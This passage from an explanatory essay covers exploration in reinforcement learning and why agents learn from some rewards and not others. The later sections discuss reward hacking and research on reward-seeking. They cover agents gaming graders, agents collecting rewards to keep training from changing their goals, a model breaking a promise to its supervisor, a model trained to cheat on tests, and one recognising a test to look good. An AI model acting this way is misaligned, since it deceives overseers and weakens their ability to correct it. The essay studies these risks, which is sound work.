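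*Prompt Driven Exploration* (2026) introduced a different use for a second model, which watches a video of a robot's failed attempt, identifies what went wrong and rewrites the robot's instructions. The robot follows the new instructions for a whole episode, much as Osband and colleagues' agents commit to one guess about the value of every action. With this method, the robot learned even on tasks where it had started with no successes. The method works only if the second model can diagnose the failure and the robot responds to changes in wording.

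A model can also write its own practice problems. *Can Self-Play Keep Improving Itself?* (2026) discusses several systems in which a proposer writes problems and a prover tries to solve them. The proposer's reward, or the choice of which problems to keep, depends on how often the prover succeeds. This is meant to keep the problems hard enough to teach something but easy enough that the prover sometimes succeeds, as self-play does for Go.

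A problem can be difficult without being useful, unlike an opponent in Go. When researchers removed the component that guided the proposer in a system called SGS and rewarded the proposer only according to the prover's success rate, it ended up writing artificially complicated problems. Another system, R-Zero, got worse after several rounds. Chen and colleagues mention the alternative of rewarding the proposer for how much the other model improves.

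Self-made problems must also lead towards the target. A theorem by Chen and Li, which *Can Self-Play Keep Improving Itself?* builds on, gives a condition for the set of problems that the prover can solve to keep growing exponentially:

ε < Φ²/2,

where ε is the error in training and Φ, the conductance, measures how readily the proposer's changes lead from familiar problems to new ones. If Φ is 0.2, the training error must stay below 2%. If new problems are harder to reach, the system can tolerate even less error.

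*Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) analyses a more favourable case, in which a long problem divides into short sections. The learner trains on these sections and combines what it has learned to solve the whole. It needs no worked solution to the long problem, but the problem must divide this way, and the learner must be able to solve the sections.

### Deliberate exploration in language models

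A novelty bonus that rewarded new ideas, and not just new wording, could in principle help a language model find its first success. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (Tuyls, Foster and colleagues, 2025) measures novelty using the model's internal activity. The model produces a list of numbers for each token in a solution, and averaging these lists gives a vector h that represents the whole solution. Solutions with similar content should have similar vectors.

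For a new solution with vector h, after n earlier ones, the bonus is

bonus(h) = hᵀ(λI + h₁h₁ᵀ + … + hₙhₙᵀ)⁻¹h,

where I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. Suppose all the vectors have length 1 and, for simplicity, λ is also 1. A solution that points in an entirely new direction then gets a bonus of 1, and one that points in the same direction as all n earlier solutions gets 1/(n + 1). The bonus therefore shrinks as the model repeats an idea, even if it uses different words.

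Tuyls and colleagues first tested the measure without any training. The model wrote a large pool of solutions, and the program picked a varied subset to send to an answer checker. On most combinations of model and task, this found a correct solution in fewer checks than picking at random. The benefit was largest on the hardest questions. Strong models almost always benefited, while the weakest gained nothing or did worse, perhaps because their internal representations were less informative.

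This reduces the number of checks but not the computation needed to write the solutions, and it can't select a correct solution if the pool doesn't contain one. It is most useful where checking is expensive. In a test with generated protein sequences, the program needed an average of 6.7 checks to find a plausible one, compared with 240 for random selection. The test used two computer-generated scores in place of the laboratory work that real checking would require.

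They then added the bonus to the reward during reinforcement learning. On the 2024 AIME problems, the resulting model solved as many problems in 80 attempts as a model trained with ordinary GRPO did in 256. It also avoided the loss of variety that had let original models overtake trained ones when both were given many attempts.

In principle, the bonus also provides a learning signal when all eight solutions are wrong, because they differ in novelty and so receive different rewards. But those differences push the model towards unusual solutions, which may be no closer to being correct. Selecting novel solutions helped with every sampling method except very random sampling, and Tuyls and colleagues suspect that incoherent text looked novel to the program. Their experiments show that deliberate exploration makes rare successes easier to find, but they did not specifically test problems that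 a model never solves.

### The Andrews-Curtis conjecture

Mathematics has many unsolved problems whose solutions could be checked reliably. Researchers have used one of them, the Andrews-Curtis conjecture from 1965, to test reinforcement learning. It resembles a puzzle in which a player has two words made from the letters x and y and their inverses. A letter next to its inverse cancels out. The player may add one word to the end of the other, invert a word, or put a letter in front of a word and that letter's inverse behind it. The aim is to reduce the pair to the single letters x and y.

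For example, a player who starts with xy and y can multiply the first word by the inverse of the second, which leaves x and y. The conjecture implies that such a sequence of moves exists for every pair of words that defines the trivial group, the group with only one element. Checking a proposed sequence is easy. Finding one may take millions or billions of moves, according to what Sergei Gukov, a mathematician at Caltech, told Scientific American, whereas a typical game of chess lasts 30 to 40.

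The best-known unsolved case is AK(3), which has a total length of only 13 letters. In *What makes math problems hard for reinforcement learning*, Shehper and colleagues (2024) noted that more than two decades of systematic computer searches had failed to solve it. They warned against concluding that no solution exists, since mathematicians had shown that other cases can have extremely long solutions. Nobody can tell from failed searches alone whether a reward is very rare or doesn't exist.

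Gukov, the study's senior author, said the team chose the problem because its difficulty would force them to develop new methods. One of their ideas was to combine several moves into one. This shortens the search, as ready-made behaviours do for Atari agents, provided the combinations are more useful than random sequences of the same length.

The study also settled a question that had been open for 39 years by showing that AK(3) has a solution under looser rules, which let the player add extra letters and words. Lisitsa (2025), in *Stable Andrews-Curtis trivialization of AK(3) revisited*, found a second proof with Prover9, a conventional theorem prover that doesn't learn from rewards. Under the original rules, AK(3) was still unsolved in June 2025, according to *Andrews-Curtis groups* (2025), although reinforcement learning had by then solved several other cases.

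### Proofs of open problems

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. When it couldn't solve a problem, it generated large numbers of variants, such as special cases and simplified versions, and trained on those it could prove or disprove. This raised its chance of proving the original. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest, after up to three days of computing.

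AlphaProof needed no worked solutions to the variants, because Lean could check each proof, but people had to translate the competition problems into Lean. The method also depends on variants, like the star graphs with five branches, that are easy enough for the model to solve and require some of the same ideas as the original problem.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published an unreleased model's results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it produced a result for roughly 9% of them. About 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean.

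The searches were short. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average at the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most powerful subscription service. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate this at 1 to 20 million tokens per result. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from one prompt to one agent.

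Random search could not have done this, so the model must have been choosing promising approaches and abandoning poor ones long before it had a complete proof to check.

Some problems took much more computing. In September, OpenAI used 10,000 agents for 88 hours on one problem, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026). If all the agents ran the whole time, that was 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years for one agent.

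One correct proof settles a mathematical problem permanently, while a model in training usually needs repeated successes before it becomes reliable. These proofs therefore show that a trained model can find extremely rare solutions, but not that it could have learned to do so from the final rewards on those problems alone.

OpenAI has published little about how the model searched. Only ten of the results came with the prompts and a summary of the model's reasoning. Outsiders can't tell from these how often the model failed before each success, or what signal indicated that an unfinished proof was worth continuing.

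## Which rewards the agent ends up learning from

If an agent learns from small rewards long before it reaches the final one, those rewards shape its early behaviour, and that behaviour affects which other rewards it finds. Suppose an agent starts each episode in front of two doors. The left door leads to a reward of 1. The right door leads to ten steps with two buttons each, and only one of the possible sequences of presses earns a reward of 10,000.

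For an agent that presses at random, the right door is worth almost ten times as much on average as the left one. But in its first hundred episodes it goes through the right door about fifty times, which gives it a 5% chance of finding the large reward. It most likely learns that the left door gives a reward and the right one doesn't. If it then takes the right door in only 1% of episodes, its average wait for the large reward rises from about 2,000 episodes to about 100,000.

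### A glitch worth a million points

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, gives an extreme example of a reward that an agent never finds. In his example, a glitch in the strategy game *StarCraft II* would give DeepMind's agent AlphaStar a million points for one sequence of 300 precise actions. Turner argues that AlphaStar would not stumble on this sequence in any realistic amount of time, so the glitch would not affect what it learned.

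Policy gradient algorithms adjust the policy using only the episodes the agent has played. Suppose two copies of AlphaStar train with the same random numbers, one on the game with the glitch and one on the game without it. The networks stay identical until one copy performs the 300 actions.

The size of the reward makes little difference. If an agent chooses between whole behaviours, a simple policy gradient rule changes its preference for behaviour k by an average of

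η × p × (R − R̄),

where η is the learning rate, p is the probability of that behaviour, R is its reward and R̄ is the agent's average reward. If AlphaStar had an even chance of getting each of the 300 actions right, p would be about 5 × 10⁻⁹¹. A million points would make up for only about 20 of the 300 choices, because 2²⁰ is roughly a million. Even with a 90% chance at each action, the agent would perform the sequence only about twice in 100 trillion attempts.

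Endless training might not help either. Turner suspects that as AlphaStar settles on strategies that already work, its chance of trying the glitch could fall exponentially. For example, if that chance starts at one in a million and falls by 1% after every episode, the chances across all episodes add up to only one in 10,000.

### Turner's claim about reward

Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) concludes more broadly that a trained agent need not care about reward at all. The essay defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward to completing the task when it can have only one. An agent can earn a lot of reward without meeting this definition.

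Suppose a person trains an agent by pressing a button whenever the agent puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. Later the agent works out that the button changes its behaviour. According to Turner, it still has no reason to press the button itself, because thoughts about the button have never led to a reward and so training has not strengthened them.

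Theorems guarantee that some learning algorithms will find the policy with the most reward, provided that the agent keeps trying everything. Turner points out that a real agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. People don't try every drug either, however rewarding some might be.

Turner later limited the essay's argument to policy gradient methods that don't use a model of the world. Turner also allows in the essay that training on a broad range of tasks might strengthen thoughts about reward, because those thoughts could help with every task, while a habit such as grabbing rubbish helps with only one. Turner had not yet analysed how starting from a pretrained language model would change the argument. Today's reasoning models start from pretrained language models and train on a broad range of tasks, so the essay is weaker evidence about them than about an agent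 that learns one game from scratch.

### What training selects for

The main counter-argument is that training reinforces whatever behavior earns reward. An agent that pursues reward directly should therefore earn at least as much reward as one that pursues something else, and more wherever the two goals conflict.

Turner accepts that training selects for reward, but replies that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns a reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training also favours agents that head for red objects. In one experiment, an agent earned rewards for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) tested agents from more than 100 training sequences in over 250 unfamiliar environments, and found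 that conspicuous features drive how agents behave there.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected that an agent has a reason to favour reward over the task unless the two match perfectly in practice, which is a very strong condition. Human raters make mistakes, for instance, so a model can often score slightly higher by predicting what a rater will like than by giving the best answer. Such opportunities are common enough for an agent to find by accident, unlike the 300-action glitch.

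Even so, the behaviour that is more common at the start has a large advantage. Suppose a model does a task as intended in 20% of attempts, succeeds in 2% by working out what the grader (the program or person that scores it) will check, and fails in the other 78%. Both successful approaches earn a reward of 1. Under the rule above, training at first strengthens the intended approach ten times as fast as the second. By the time the model succeeds in 99% of attempts, the second approach's share of successes has fallen from 9% to 0.6%. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer dynamics" of this kind.

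If the grader gave the second approach a slightly higher reward, that approach could eventually replace the first. But this would take a long time, because the rule multiplies the approach's small advantage by its small probability, and in practice the agent might stop trying the second approach altogether.

Wider exploration makes an agent more likely to find the rewards its designers want it to find, but also the ones they don't. Mhammedi and Cohan, for example, blocked a bug in *Montezuma's Revenge* before running their random search. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* applies the same reasoning to motives, meaning internal features that guide a model's behaviour, not feelings. A model might write a correct program because it is trying to help the user or to pass the tests. If it never acts on the second motive, training can't strengthen that motive.

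### Refusing the first cigarette

An agent might also avoid a reward on purpose. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, calls this deliberate incomplete exploration. For example, people who don't want to become addicted to nicotine can refuse their first cigarette because they already know that smoking could change what they want.

Byrnes considers an agent that predicts the results of its plans and uses its value function to choose between them. Each reward the agent receives adjusts that value function. With enough exploration, the value function would come to predict reward perfectly, and the agent would choose plans solely for the reward they would bring.

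But suppose the agent currently wants rubbish in the bin. It can foresee that pressing its own reward button would make it want more presses and lose interest in rubbish. That would be bad for its current goal, so it leaves the button alone. The same foresight stops it from dropping an anvil on its head to see what happens. This agent avoids a reward because it understands what the reward would do, whereas AlphaStar misses the glitch because it doesn't know about it.

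Byrnes also considered reasons why this might not work:

- **Thoughts are harder to avoid than actions.** If an agent earns a reward for saying what it believes, sooner or later it will say something it only 95% believes and earn the same reward. Then it may do so at 90%. Over time it learns that only the words matter.
- **The agent can't avoid every mistaken reward.** A person can go through life without nicotine, but human raters will sometimes reward the wrong answer during training, whatever the agent prefers.

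An agent with foresight that wants raspberries but is rewarded for blueberries might instead collect blueberries so that training doesn't change its preferences. Byrnes suggests that the better strategy depends on how training works. Avoiding blueberries protects the agent's preference for raspberries if every reward immediately changes what it wants, but a high score may protect that preference better if training evaluates the whole policy at the end of each episode.

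Neither strategy is necessarily good for the designers. Byrnes would be glad if agents never seized control of their own rewards, but worries that they might also protect goals that were still wrong.

### Finding a reward by reasoning

An agent that understands its situation may not need to find a reward by chance. Byrnes illustrates this with a smoker who has never heard of e-cigarettes. A friend explains that they are just as satisfying as cigarettes in every way, but cheaper and healthier. If the smoker fully believes this and the friend offers a permanent switch, the smoker will accept without having tried an e-cigarette. Similarly, an agent might learn that a reward button exists, work out what it does and decide to press it.

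This removes much of the protection that a long sequence of actions provides. An agent that read a player's description of the *StarCraft* glitch could perform all 300 actions on its first attempt, even though it would never have found them by chance.

But the smoker already wanted what e-cigarettes provide. In Byrnes's second example, someone secretly uses a device to stimulate your brain's reward system whenever you look at wispy clouds, and you come to like looking at them. If you then found out about the device, you would not immediately stop liking clouds and want only the device. Reasoning can show an agent how to get a reward, but the agent will act on this only if it already cares about reward or about something the reward would bring.

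Byrnes wrote these arguments as a debate between an optimist and a pessimist, and ended up closer to the pessimist. Byrnes concluded that a brain-like AI would learn to scheme if its rewards depended only on outward behaviour and results. This judgement was about a hypothetical kind of AI, and Byrnes had not thought much about language models.

### Testing whether models follow the grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models act on information about rewards. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. This definition excludes Turner's rubbish collector, which earns rewards without thinking about them.

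A model that wants to please the grader and one that wants to do what its developers intend behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. The researchers separated the two by changing what a model believed:

1. They made two copies of the same model.
2. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards one behaviour and another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers a different one. For the other copy, they swapped the two preferences.
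3. They gave both copies the same task, without mentioning these preferences.
4. They measured how much the behaviour of the two copies differed. The more each copy followed its own version of the grader's preference, the more reward-seeking the model was.

Stating the grader's preference in the instructions would have been less reliable, because a model might not believe it. A model might also recognise a test and choose the answer that makes it look good, as GPT-5.5 did in one example.

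They applied the method to versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, that were saved at different stages of reinforcement learning and had no safety training. In one task, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could complete its work only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise, with each figure based on about 300 attempts.

| Stage of training | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
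|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The fall to 9% is more informative than the 87%, which alone would show little because a model that only cared about finishing its work might also break the promise. The late version of the model usually gave up on the task when it had learned that the grader preferred honesty.

A second experiment tested coding habits with no moral significance, such as using single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, the model increasingly sided with the grader during training, although the strength of the trend varied between tests. The results changed little when the documents set two other authorities against each other, so the model was not just becoming more responsive to documents in general.

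The researchers also tested gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights. A version trained to cheat on tests for a higher score shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

These results support Byrnes's point about reasoning. The models learned about the grader's supposed preferences from documents rather than from rewards, yet they changed their behaviour to match. An agent like this could pursue a reward that it had never received in training.

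Højmark and colleagues note that their test can't distinguish a model that wants reward for its own sake from one that pleases the grader for some other purpose, such as avoiding modification. They also treat reward-seeking as something a model may do on only some kinds of task. The o3 versions had no safety training, so the results may not apply to the model that OpenAI released.

The effect may also depend on the model or its training. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was one person's course project, but vigji published the code and results, and Olmo is easier for others to examine than o3. One possible explanation is that o3 had more, or more varied, reinforcement learning.

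### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Task variety could matter because a model can practice a general strategy on every kind of task, but a task-specific habit on only one. Suppose a model makes a million training attempts. On each kind of task, it uses a habit specific to that task in 10% of attempts and reasons about what the grader will reward in 0.01%. Both approaches always earn the reward.

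| Kinds of task | Rewarded uses of each habit | Rewarded uses of reasoning about the grader |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 100 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 100 |

With more than a thousand kinds of task, reasoning about the grader gets more reinforcement than any single habit, even though it started a thousand times less common. If it had started another ten times rarer, ten times as many kinds of task would have made up for it. *Physics of RL* reports a similar pattern in a more detailed mathematical model, where enough variety lets reward-seeking win from a very low starting probability.

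In December 2026, Apollo Research published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The paper introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a general framework for questions such as which rewards an agent learns from. It measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Most arguments about why traits spread during training are still qualitative, and the framework is meant to let researchers test them quantitatively. The researchers checked it against experiments with different models and training methods.

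Varied training should favour general strategies, and seeking reward is one of them. This partly answers Turner's question of why training would strengthen thoughts about reward in particular. But doing what the user intended is also a general strategy, so varied training should favour it too. The two strategies earn different rewards only where the grader makes mistakes, so adding more kinds of task won't favour doing what the user intended over seeking reward if the grader still rewards both equally.

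The framework of van der Weij and colleagues concerns how traits become more common, so it applies most directly to traits that a model already shows at least occasionally. A pretrained language model has been trained on a lot of text about tests, graders and cheating, and may reason about them from the start of reinforcement learning. AlphaStar, by contrast, would have to perform the 300 actions once before training could make it more likely to use the glitch.
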